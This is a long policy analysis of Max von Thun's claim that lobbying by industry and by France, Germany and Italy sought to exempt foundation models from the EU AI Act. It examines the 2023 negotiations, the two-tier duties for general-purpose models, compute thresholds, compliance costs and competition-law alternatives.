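# Max von Thun on industry lobbying and the EU AI Act's rules for foundation models

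## Who Max von Thun is and what the AI Act asks of foundation models

Max von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute. He argues that in 2023 technology companies and the governments speaking for them tried to remove foundation models from the binding part of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The attempt failed, but he says the pressure returned when the EU began to implement the law. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that other companies can build many different applications on. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral.

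Von Thun made the first half of this claim in *To Innovate or to Regulate?*, a chapter published on 12 March 2024 by the AI Now Institute, a US research group. He calls the effort to exempt foundation models "ultimately unsuccessful". He also expects the controversy to continue into the Act's implementation, based on remarks the French president, Emmanuel Macron, made after the deal. The second half of the claim was therefore a prediction, and the chapter is not evidence that it came true.

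Max von Thun leads research and advocacy in Europe for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. The institute runs programmes on anti-monopoly law and on technology and power, and the September issue of its *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) covered European measures to depend less on US technology corporations. According to the institute's staff biography, *Max von Thun*, he previously advised UK parliamentarians on economic policy, headed research at the Centre for Entrepreneurs, and advised companies on technology and competition rules in Britain and the EU. He holds a postgraduate diploma in EU competition law.

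That background shows in the 2024 chapter, where he treats the dispute over foundation models as one example of European governments' habit of asking for lighter rules or bigger subsidies for their own firms. His other examples are telecoms, rail and semiconductors. He is as wary of national champions (domestic companies that a government favours in the hope that they will compete worldwide) as he is of Big Tech, the largest US technology companies. Some of the remedies he wants are outside the AI Act. He complains, for instance, that the Digital Markets Act, the EU law restricting the conduct of dominant platforms, does not list foundation models among the services it covers. He writes much less about the harm a powerful model might do, or about whether rules for models are a good way to prevent it. A competition specialist will be quick to see a corporate interest behind an argument about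 competitiveness. He may well be right in a given case, but whether the interest exists and whether the argument is sound need to be checked separately.

In an October 2026 Marketplace interview, *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era*, von Thun acknowledged that European consumers wait longer for new features because of the EU's strict technology laws, which he described as aimed at protecting them.

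### How the law came to cover models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones and set transparency rules for some of the rest. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists social scoring as a banned practice and software that sorts job applicants' CVs as a high-risk use. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the political deal that followed, reports that the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk.

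A company that made a model and supplied it to others had almost no duties under this scheme. It had to cooperate "as appropriate" with the firms that built products on the model, and those firms carried the legal burden. The Commission had narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers, which a firm would acquire for one known purpose. The arrangement works poorly when thousands of firms build on the same language model. A small company that builds a hiring tool on such a model may be unable to find a flaw in it, let alone fix it, and every other product built on that model has the same flaw.

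Member states had started to argue about whether the Act should cover general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In the Council, where their governments negotiate, the Slovenian presidency left general-purpose AI out of the text. The French presidency that followed wrote it back in under a new title, though France took the other side of the argument in late 2023. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT's launch. It extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI and left the details for later, but a provider could avoid the requirements by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of use. Von Thun's chapter describes the arrival of generative AI as triggering a "scramble" to update the law. That is a fair description of 2023, though the debate had begun earlier.

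The European Parliament was slower to agree its position on the Act and so had time to react. That position, adopted on 14 June 2023, would have required developers of all foundation models to work with independent experts to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Developers of generative models would also have had to disclose that content was AI-generated, design their models not to produce illegal content, and publish summaries of their copyrighted training data.

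Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated the final text in a trilogue, the closed three-way bargaining that produces most EU laws. During those talks, France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving foundation models to self-regulation. The deal of 8 December 2023 kept binding duties for models but required only the most capable ones to assess and reduce risks. Parliament had wanted that requirement to cover all of them. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the two-tier structure to the Commission, to proposals by the Spanish presidency and to the EU's Digital Services Act, which likewise puts light duties on all online platforms and heavier ones on very large platforms. The three governments' intervention was therefore not the only source of the narrowing.

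### What providers have to do

The Act uses the term general-purpose AI model, or GPAI model. *Article 51*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of the law, defines this as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models still in research or development before release. It contains no number, but the European Commission's guidelines, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, set a threshold. A model counts as GPAI if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on a computer. The rules apply wherever the provider is located, and OpenAI and Anthropic are in scope, as Stan noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*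 (2026).

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the current consolidated text, sets four main duties for every GPAI provider:

- Keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees GPAI models.
- Give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties.
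- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who opt out of data mining.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

The first two duties do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights and architecture, unless the model poses systemic risk. All four duties concern documentation, disclosure or copyright, and none requires a company to make its model safer.

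That obligation applies to the upper tier, models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* quotes the definition of systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of GPAI models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products that depend on the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (August 2026) lists the risks the Commission has in view: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of control over a model, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

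Providers of such models must notify the Commission and evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods. According to RGPD's copy of *Article 55*, this includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and attack.

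### The threshold

Whether a model is in the upper tier depends mostly on how much computation its training took. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would pass that threshold after about 29 days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 2023 deal let providers argue that a model above the threshold does not present systemic risks.

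Computation is attractive as a legal test mainly because it is easy to count, but it is a rough proxy for danger. Negotiators in the trilogue considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* warned that any such threshold would become outdated, because smaller models with more and better training data were already outperforming larger ones. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update that the Commission had not committed to making. The text in force since July 2026 still uses 10^25, which the Commission says is under review.

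Raising the threshold would free some companies from the heavier duties, so they have an obvious reason to want it. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. But the same report lists Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, among the experts who favour revising it, so a call to change the threshold does not by itself show that someone is lobbying for a weaker law.

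### Fines and dates

Article 101 of the AI Act caps the fines the European Commission can impose on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. The maximum fine is €3 billion for a company with €100 billion in turnover and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for a start-up with €100 million. The maximum can therefore be a larger share of a small firm's turnover, although the Commission must keep any actual fine proportionate. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. The provider has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

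The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the GPAI duties began to apply only on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until its enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), those powers include demanding documents, obtaining access to models and requiring corrective measures. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, EUbusiness reports.

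These dates did not change when the EU amended the Act in 2026. The amending law, part of a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026. The duties for models, which three large governments had wanted to keep out of the law, are thus enforceable well before the high-risk rules at the core of the 2021 proposal. It is unclear how vigorously the Commission will use its powers. By October 2026 it was already facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

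### Two kinds of code

Much of the argument about von Thun's claim turns on the word "code", which the two episodes use for different things.

Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that France, Germany and Italy opposed statutory rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for an interim period. Critics questioned whether this would be mandatory. One objection on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) was that nobody outside the company would check whether it kept its commitments, and that it would face no sanction if it did not.

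Signing the 2025 code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to GPAI providers either way. Article 53 lets providers rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (an official European technical standard) is available. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission some other adequate means of complying.

A company that fails to report a serious incident involving a model with systemic risk breaks the law under the Act, whether or not it signed the code of practice. Under the 2023 proposal, it would only have broken a promise and would not have been penalized at first.

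The content of the code of practice matters because the Act's wording is general. A provider must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but the article does not specify how many tests that takes or who should run them. A code with few requirements can therefore make a binding duty light in practice. Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, sees a growing role for technology platforms as "co-stewards of regulation" in the pairing of a binding Act with a voluntary code, and warns of regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies come to steer the regulator.

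A weak code of practice could give a company only limited protection, because following the code does not create a legal presumption that the company complies. Only a harmonised standard does that, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested one for GPAI models. The Commission points providers to the code instead, and must take commitments under it into account when setting a fine. Companies therefore had good reason to care about how the code was drafted in 2025, even though the duties themselves were already law.

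## The 2023 proposal to let foundation-model companies regulate themselves

In late October 2023 the negotiators of the AI Act seemed close to agreeing on rules for foundation models. After the trilogue of 24 October they were working on a tiered approach, with light duties for most models and stricter ones for the few most powerful, which came mainly from outside Europe. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, note that this meant Parliament had given up its plan to apply the same rules to every foundation model.

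Spain, which chaired the Council that autumn, turned the approach into a draft on 5 November. Every provider would have to document its model's capabilities and limits and prove that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. The Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the law taking effect, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself.

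At a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy turned against any rules for foundation models. The talks broke down when Parliament's negotiators walked out because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate, Table.Media reported. Table.Media and Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of the European Parliament (MEP) Axel Voss, date the walk-out to Friday 10 November, while Kohn and van Neerven place it at the meeting on the 9th. Zenner told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as he left the room he would have given the law at most a 10% chance.

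### The three-country paper

France, Germany and Italy circulated their alternative on Saturday 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) was published a day later. In their short text, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the governments argue that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems". Developers of foundation models would follow codes of conduct instead.

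The only mandatory part of this self-regulation was a model card, a published description of each model. The governments said a card could include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations, and the results of bias studies and security tests. They wanted no penalties at first. After an observation period, the EU could set up a sanction system if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the breaches, but only after an impact assessment.

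Under the proposal, the law would have covered ChatGPT, which is an application, but not GPT-4, the model that powers it (Meyer, 2023, *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*). Suppose GPT-4 tended to mark down CVs from women. OpenAI would have had to publish a model card, perhaps with its bias studies attached. A recruitment firm that built a CV-sorting tool on GPT-4 would have had the legal duty to deal with the bias, but could not have retrained the model.

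Jascha Bareis overstates the case a little in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) by objecting that nobody outside the company would check its promises. The governments wrote that an AI governance body "could check" the model cards, and that the authority should make suspected violations public, although nothing obliged the body to check anything.

The governments also rejected the tiered approach outright, even though the stricter tier would have applied mostly to American companies. According to The Decoder, they worried that a code binding only the major providers could reduce trust in smaller European ones.

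### Parliament's refusal and the December deal

Voss replied that Parliament could not accept the proposal, and an unnamed parliamentary official told Euractiv it was "a declaration of war". But the three governments needed only one more government to block the law. The Council normally passes laws by qualified majority, which requires 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, and France, Germany and Italy have almost half that population. On 21 November Table.Media reported that there was no qualified majority for binding model rules.

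The Commission had offered a compromise on 19 November. Every provider would publish a model card. Providers of models with systemic risk, which would at first be measured by computing power, would also accept extra monitoring. The Commission would draw up non-binding codes of practice. Kohn and van Neerven found no mention of sanctions in the text.

Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* shows that neither side had changed its position by 27 November. MEPs would accept a code of conduct if it came with basic binding duties and with rules on testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The Spanish presidency told them it would not go beyond codes of conduct.

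The final trilogue opened on 6 December. Disagreement over foundation models had nearly prevented the law a month earlier, but negotiators reached provisional terms on them by early Thursday, the 7th, IAPP reported. The rules for police use of AI then delayed the rest of the deal until late on Friday. The deal kept binding duties for foundation models, in two tiers. In its press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament took credit for the heavier duties on models with systemic risk and said MEPs had insisted on letting providers of those models rely on codes of practice until official standards exist. The code that caused the next dispute, in 2025, therefore had Parliament's backing as well as the Commission's.

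### Whether the risk lies in the application

Industry had already argued for the three governments' main premise, that the law should regulate the risk of applications and not the technology. Microsoft urged the Commission to take this approach in March 2023, and 15 trade associations led by CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, asked for the same thing in September. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, also made the case in a statement that Willison (2023) quotes. Mensch argued that although people can write malware in the C programming language, governments ban the malware and do not regulate the language.

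This is partly right, since a model that ranks documents well harms nobody until an employer uses it to rank people, and the developer may not know that the employer exists. The comparison with C is weaker, because a programmer has to know how to write malware in C, while a language model can supply some of that knowledge. Any biases the model picked up in training also carry over into every product built on it.

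The law professor Philipp Hacker gave an economic reply in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), arguing that it is better to repair a fault once at the source than a thousand times in deployment. Law and economics scholars call the party who can prevent a harm most cheaply the least-cost avoider, and generally want that party to bear the duty to prevent it. If a repair to the model costs F, and each of n firms that build on the model would otherwise spend d, the repair at the source is cheaper whenever F is less than n × d. If 1,000 firms would each spend €20,000, for example, repairing the model is cheaper as long as it costs less than €20 million. Hacker also cited an estimate that compliance would cost about 1% of development costs for models somewhat below GPT-4.

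The argument for fixing faults at the source assumes that the fault is in the model and that the developer can find it without knowing the final use. That holds when a model has weak security or will help with cyberattacks. It holds less well when a hiring tool fails because the employer gave it bad data, and the Act regulates the application in such cases anyway. The argument therefore supports adding duties on models while keeping the duties on applications.

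In another comparison, Google told member states that a stricter tier for advanced models was like regulating the details of car production instead of running crash tests, according to *Byte by byte*, a November 2023 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels. But attacking a finished model to see how it fails is roughly the software equivalent of a crash test.

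The three governments also did not hold strictly to their premise that the risk lies only in the application. They wanted codes of conduct to secure models "against abuse", and they wanted model cards to include bias studies and security tests of the model. None of that makes sense if the model itself poses no risk. Voss noticed this at the time, writing that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was asking for. By then the two sides disagreed less about whether developers should test and document their models than about whether anyone could punish them for failing to do so.

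Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes a different objection from Gabriele Mazzini, the main drafter of the Commission's 2021 proposal. Mazzini blames poor law-making on time pressure and alarmism after ChatGPT, and would have preferred to close specific legal gaps. His criticism of the drafting is fair, though governments had been arguing about general-purpose AI since 2021. It does not address the problem facing the recruitment firm with the biased model.

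### Von Thun's account of the lobbying

Von Thun begins with an open letter that Siemens, Airbus, Renault, Heineken and other large companies signed in June 2023, warning that the Act would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". He describes the letter as a call to water down the law. He then cites the trade associations' September letter and notes that most of its signatories represented large corporate interests. He discusses the governments only after these letters, and describes them as worried about economic competitiveness.

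Bareis argued that the three-country paper would shift costs from the biggest AI companies to the thousands of firms and public bodies that use their models. Siemens, Renault and Heineken, which signed the June letter, are mostly users. Yet the letter complained that companies "developing and implementing" foundation models would face disproportionate costs, so at least some of the firms to which costs would shift did not share Bareis's view.

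Von Thun writes that "reports suggested" two start-ups, Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, heavily lobbied their governments to adopt the codes-of-conduct approach, and he cites a single news article about Mistral. He calls the role of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an investor in Mistral and an adviser to it, "particularly controversial". By the end of the chapter he drops the qualification and refers to the role of French and German "champions" in lobbying for preferential treatment.

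The later evidence mostly supports the bolder version. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reported that Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Lobby papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl show that the company asked the government to regulate applications rather than models, a position the government later took. In France, representatives of Mistral and another start-up, Dust, dined with President Macron. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state act on it the next. This is good evidence that the companies had access and that they and the governments wanted the same thing, but weaker evidence that the companies changed anyone's mind, since Macron had wanted a national AI industry since 2018.

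O's case is similar. He helped start the June letter and wrote that Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models. Corporate Europe Observatory suggests he had changed his position, because he called for more regulation as a minister in 2022. But von Thun quotes O saying in 2021, also while minister, that putting "regulation before innovation" was "nonsense". His views were already mixed before Mistral existed, which makes it harder to attribute his later ones to his stake in the company.

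Von Thun's source for O's role is Corporate Europe Observatory's report *Byte by byte*. The report quotes him as an expert on market concentration, so he and the group are not independent sources.

### Counting meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* reports that MEPs had registered 277 meetings about AI in 2023, and that 185 of them, or two-thirds, were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022. It used records of MEPs' meetings that the data project Parltrack had collected on 12 October 2023. It counted a meeting as being about AI if the title or a related field mentioned AI in any language, and sorted the lobbyists by type from public information. Of 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

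Industry's share of the Commission's meetings was therefore 87%, though Vranken gives 86% in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. In March 2024 the same group gave 78% for 2023. The later count may cover the whole year, while the earlier one ended in the autumn. By any of these figures, industry had far more meetings than everyone else combined.

Influence is harder to infer from these meeting counts. "Industry" includes companies on both sides of the question. Meyer reported that the creative sector wanted rules for foundation models because it wanted to know what was in the training data. Of the 277 meetings with MEPs, 225 took place before Parliament's vote in June 2023, and Parliament then adopted the toughest position of the three institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory responds that MEPs had by then dropped an earlier plan to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. But Voss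 had openly opposed that plan, arguing that it would cover many harmless activities, so lobbying is only one possible explanation for the change. The counts also exclude meetings with national governments, where the November proposal originated.

The position papers that the group obtained from the Swedish government are more informative, because they record what companies asked for. Microsoft wanted to delete the references to independent experts, and the adopted law does not require such experts. Google wanted negotiators to reject the stricter tier, but the law includes one. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the disclosure of copyrighted training data, but the law requires a summary of training content for all general-purpose models, whereas Parliament had asked for it only for generative ones. By 13 October Microsoft, the largest American lobbyist, was arguing that the law should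 cover only the most capable models, while France, Germany and Italy would soon reject any separate tier for such models.

### Whether the push failed

Von Thun judges the governments' push by whether it achieved self-regulation. He calls it "ultimately a failure" and credits Parliament and civil society with stopping it. Corporate Europe Observatory, writing in the same month, compared the outcome with Parliament's proposal and concluded that the push "proved largely successful", because most of the proposal's binding duties were gone.

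| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to assess and reduce risks | All foundation models | None | Models with systemic risk |
| Independent experts | Mandatory | A public body "could" check model cards | No requirement |
| Stricter tier for the most capable models | No | Opposed | Yes |
| Summary of training data | Generative models | Not mentioned | All general-purpose models |

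Von Thun is right when the law is compared with the three-country paper. The governments opposed tiers, initial penalties and statutory duties for models, but the law includes tiers, fines and statutory duties. The power to fine took effect a year after the duties.

Corporate Europe Observatory is right that the final text lost much of Parliament's June position. But it blames the three governments for too much of the loss, because Parliament had accepted the tiered approach in October, before they intervened. The Spanish draft of 5 November is a better baseline for judging the effect of the November push. Compared with that draft, the final text dropped mandatory audits for the most powerful models, which is a real loss, but kept the two tiers and the systemic-risk assessments. The final text is also tougher than the Commission's compromise, which had no sanctions.

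Hacker's assessment fell between the two. He found the duties for systemic-risk models "fairly comprehensive and good" but the minimum standards for all other models too weak. In Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023), he pointed to Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released two days after the deal. It rivalled GPT-3.5 at a much smaller size, and he thought models of that class needed basic safety duties too. Corporate Europe Observatory complained similarly that only GPT-4 met the computing threshold in March 2024. That complaint is much weaker now because many models have since approached the threshold.

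The group's other evidence is that the companies seemed pleased. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, spoke of "significant improvements on the finish line". Andrulis's remark suggests that late lobbying achieved something, but Mensch's could equally mean that the law was less burdensome than he had feared. A year later Mensch still called the rules workable, but Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*, reported that he also thought they might be too focused on technology. He had made the same complaint in November 2023, so he probably had not won the argument.

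## Whether weaker rules help European AI companies

France, Germany and Italy wanted to keep foundation models out of the binding law mainly for economic reasons. They argued that strict rules on models burden a young European company more than Google or Microsoft, and that the company would grow faster without them. Europe would then have large AI companies of its own and depend less on American ones. But a start-up might grow quickly under light rules and still depend on American chips and cloud services.

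Von Thun records that Jean-Noël Barrot, who succeeded Cédric O as France's digital minister, warned that excessive regulation could kill Europe's ability to produce its own leaders in generative AI. *History repeats itself with Europes AI Act*, an opinion piece in the German financial paper Börsen-Zeitung, adds that strict early rules strengthen foreign rivals that do not face comparable demands. But the Act also binds those rivals when they sell in the EU. A European start-up could still be at a disadvantage, because it may need European customers from the beginning, while an American company can launch at home first and bring the model to Europe later.

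Zach Meyers, of the Centre on Regulation in Europe in Brussels, makes a more careful argument in *Better Regulation and the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). He points out that AI companies spend heavily on computing power and almost none of them makes a profit yet, so their investors are betting on what the market and the law will look like years from now. The Act lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list and change which models count as posing systemic risk, so a product funded under one set of rules could have to be sold under another. Google can absorb such a change, but the risk may prevent a start-up from finding an investor at all.

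Meyers is asking for predictable rules, though, and the three governments' plan to decide on penalties later would have left investors guessing too.

### What compliance would cost

Hacker's figure of about 1% of development costs matches an estimate in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which the non-profit The Future Society published shortly before the final trilogue. The analysis estimates the cost of the extra work for a single model under Parliament's article on foundation models, the strictest text under negotiation. Testing the model would take five additional people three months and cost about €362,500 at San Francisco salaries. Outside evaluators would cost about €101,000, including an allowance for models that fail the first time. Documentation and a quality management system would add €360,000.

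The group then compared the bill with the investment it takes to build the model, most of which, for GPT-4, went on chips. Adding up its items gives these totals:

| Training computation (operations) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
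| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society concluded that compliance costs were negligible and recommended stricter rules than the negotiators were considering. But its figures also support the champions' complaint. The largest model requires about 33 times as much investment as the smallest but less than twice as much compliance spending, so compliance costs are 19 times as large a share of investment for the smallest model.

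For a start-up, the true share is probably higher than 1.34%. The group assumed the same €41 million staff bill at every size, which is half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. With a staff bill of €5 million, the investment in the smallest model drops to about €24 million and the share rises to a little over 3%. The group also counted the full purchase price of the chips, but a company that rents them spends less, which also raises the share. The group left out the cost of copyright duties and delayed launches. A company that releases several models a year also pays for compliance several times.

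Other assumptions have the opposite effect. The group estimated that San Francisco salaries are two to three times European ones, and Parliament's text was stricter than the law that passed. The group called the result a back-of-the-envelope calculation, based on public data, interviews with experts and the cost of certifying products such as cars and medical devices.

Even 3% would not have stopped Mistral, which raised €385 million in December 2023 alone, according to Sacra's *Mistral*. The full bill for the smallest model in the table is about 0.2% of that sum. Hacker's judgement in Verfassungsblog that Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford basic safety work looks right, at least for Mistral. It applies less to a company with ten employees and no lawyer. One interviewee told TechRepublic in August 2025 that start-ups were having the hardest time with the Act because they lacked in-house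 legal support.

The adopted law spares such a company most of this cost anyway. Below the systemic-risk threshold, it requires neither the evaluations nor the quality management system, which together make up nearly all of the €0.82 million. The company must still provide documentation, for which The Future Society started from a figure of €20,000 to €30,000, and meet copyright duties, which The Future Society did not price. Such a threshold favours small companies over large ones. The 2023 proposal would have spared Google and Microsoft as well, so it is hard to see how it would have helped Mistral catch up with them.

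### Trust as a reason for strict rules

Von Thun says little about compliance costs. In *Europe’s tech deregulation destined to backfire*, an opinion piece for Project Syndicate, von Thun (2025) accepts that small businesses have struggled with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but argues that Europe fell behind the United States in technology decades before the GDPR existed and that the AI Act is too recent for anyone to judge its effect. This is a good reply to people who blame EU law for the gap, but it does not show whether the law will now widen it.

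In the AI Now chapter, von Thun goes further and argues that strict safety rules can help European industry, because people will not use AI widely until they trust it. The Commission has said the same. Neither the chapter nor the essay offers evidence that regulation has increased AI use anywhere. Meyers cites a Eurostat figure showing that 13.48% of European firms use AI, and thinks technology companies have sometimes held back features in Europe partly because of the Act. Low use could reflect distrust, but it could as easily reflect missing skills or products that were not yet good enough.

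The argument also has a gap, because trust in AI doesn't necessarily help European companies more than others. If the law makes a German hospital trust AI, the hospital can buy from OpenAI as easily as from Mistral. Trust gives European companies an advantage only where the law makes up for a reputation they lack. A buyer who knows Microsoft but not a start-up might choose the start-up if the law guaranteed that somebody had tested its model. But the Act requires testing only for models with systemic risk, so the companies that most need this guarantee are the least likely to have it.

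### Restraining the rivals instead

Von Thun's main alternative is to act against the dominant companies. In *EU does not need to wait for the AI Act to act*, an early 2024 article for Euractiv, he gave the EU credit for the Act but noted that its duties for models would not apply until mid-2025 at the earliest. Meanwhile, he wrote, a handful of technology giants were using their control of computing power, data and talent to take over the AI market, partly by tying challengers to them through exclusive partnerships. He wanted the EU to use its existing powers under competition law and the Digital Markets Act.

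In his Project Syndicate essay, von Thun argues that Europe lacks large technology companies because the Commission has enforced its laws weakly. He says it rarely used its powers to break up monopolies or block takeovers of promising rivals, and that Big Tech crushed Aptoide, a Portuguese app store, and bought iZettle, Skype and DeepMind. But PayPal, which bought iZettle, is not usually counted as Big Tech, and nobody knows what DeepMind would have become without Google's money and computers.

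He then concedes that American firms were far better at using the openings that enforcement did create, which weakens his argument considerably. Following the legal scholar Anu Bradford, he attributes this to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, differing national rules, a dislike of risk and trouble attracting foreign talent. Meyers, who worries about the burden of the AI Act, cites Bradford for much the same view. So he and Meyers agree that something other than regulation explains most of Europe's weakness, and stricter antitrust would not by itself supply the missing capital.

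Von Thun wants regulation and investment together. He argues that regulators struggle to control companies too big to care about fines when there are no European alternatives, and that public money for European firms will be wasted or go to the American giants if rules aren't enforced. He quotes the former chief executive of Aleph Alpha, who said in 2024 that the big players can "use one monopoly to endlessly fund the fight for dominance" in a new field.

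Cloud computing best supports von Thun's argument. A start-up without data centres has to rent computing power, often from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which also make or finance competing models. If the provider charges a high fee for moving data out, the start-up cannot easily leave. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2024 analysis by the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, supports him on cloud computing but not on models. It found vigorous competition between AI start-ups and large companies, with no monopolistic gatekeepers yet, but it also found that smaller firms depended on cloud infrastructure dominated by Big Tech.

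The DMA could deal with the fees. It lists types of service, and the companies the Commission names as gatekeepers for each must obey a set of bans. Cloud services were on the list from the start, but the Commission named no cloud provider in its first round. In 2024, von Thun objected to this and to the absence of foundation models from the list. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. On 24 June 2026 it provisionally named both as gatekeepers, although neither met the law's numerical thresholds, according to CSIS's *Brussels vs. Brussels*. At the beginning of October, Stan (2026) reported in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that the Commission planned to make the decision final in November.

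He has had less success on models. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission's first review of the DMA found no current need to revise the law, but pointed to cloud and AI as the next priorities. Von Thun responded in an Open Markets Institute statement that the Commission must adapt the DMA to AI or Europe will struggle to build its own alternatives.

In his Euractiv article, von Thun recommended using competition powers because the AI Act was slow. But the Act's duties for models began to apply in August 2025, three months before the Commission opened its cloud investigations. He can fairly blame the Commission for that delay. Still, a start-up that needs help this year cannot count on antitrust.

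His remaining objection is that a race to build champions rewards "well-connected corporations". He notes that France and Germany paid out nearly four-fifths of the state aid that the Commission approved, and that smaller countries resent this. Mistral was well connected, and not only through O. Fortune (2025) reports that another early adviser and major shareholder, a founder of the French company Alan, had earlier sought backing for a state-supported AI non-profit. But von Thun also wants subsidies and public procurement, and officials have to choose who gets those. He would need to explain why well-connected companies would do worse under his programme than under the one he criticises.

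### The Microsoft deal as a test

On 26 February 2024, less than three months after the political agreement on the Act, Microsoft announced that it had invested €15 million in Mistral and would offer Mistral's models on Azure, its cloud platform. According to RTÉ's *Microsoft's deal with Mistral AI faces EU scrutiny*, the investment would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round. Kim van Sparrentak, an MEP who had worked on the Act, said the story about European champions seemed to have been "a front for American-influenced big tech lobby". Her colleague Alexandra Geese also questioned the conduct of the French government, which had no immediate comment. Von Thun told Reuters that the deal "exposes as a farce Mistral's efforts to derail the AI Act" in the name of a European champion.

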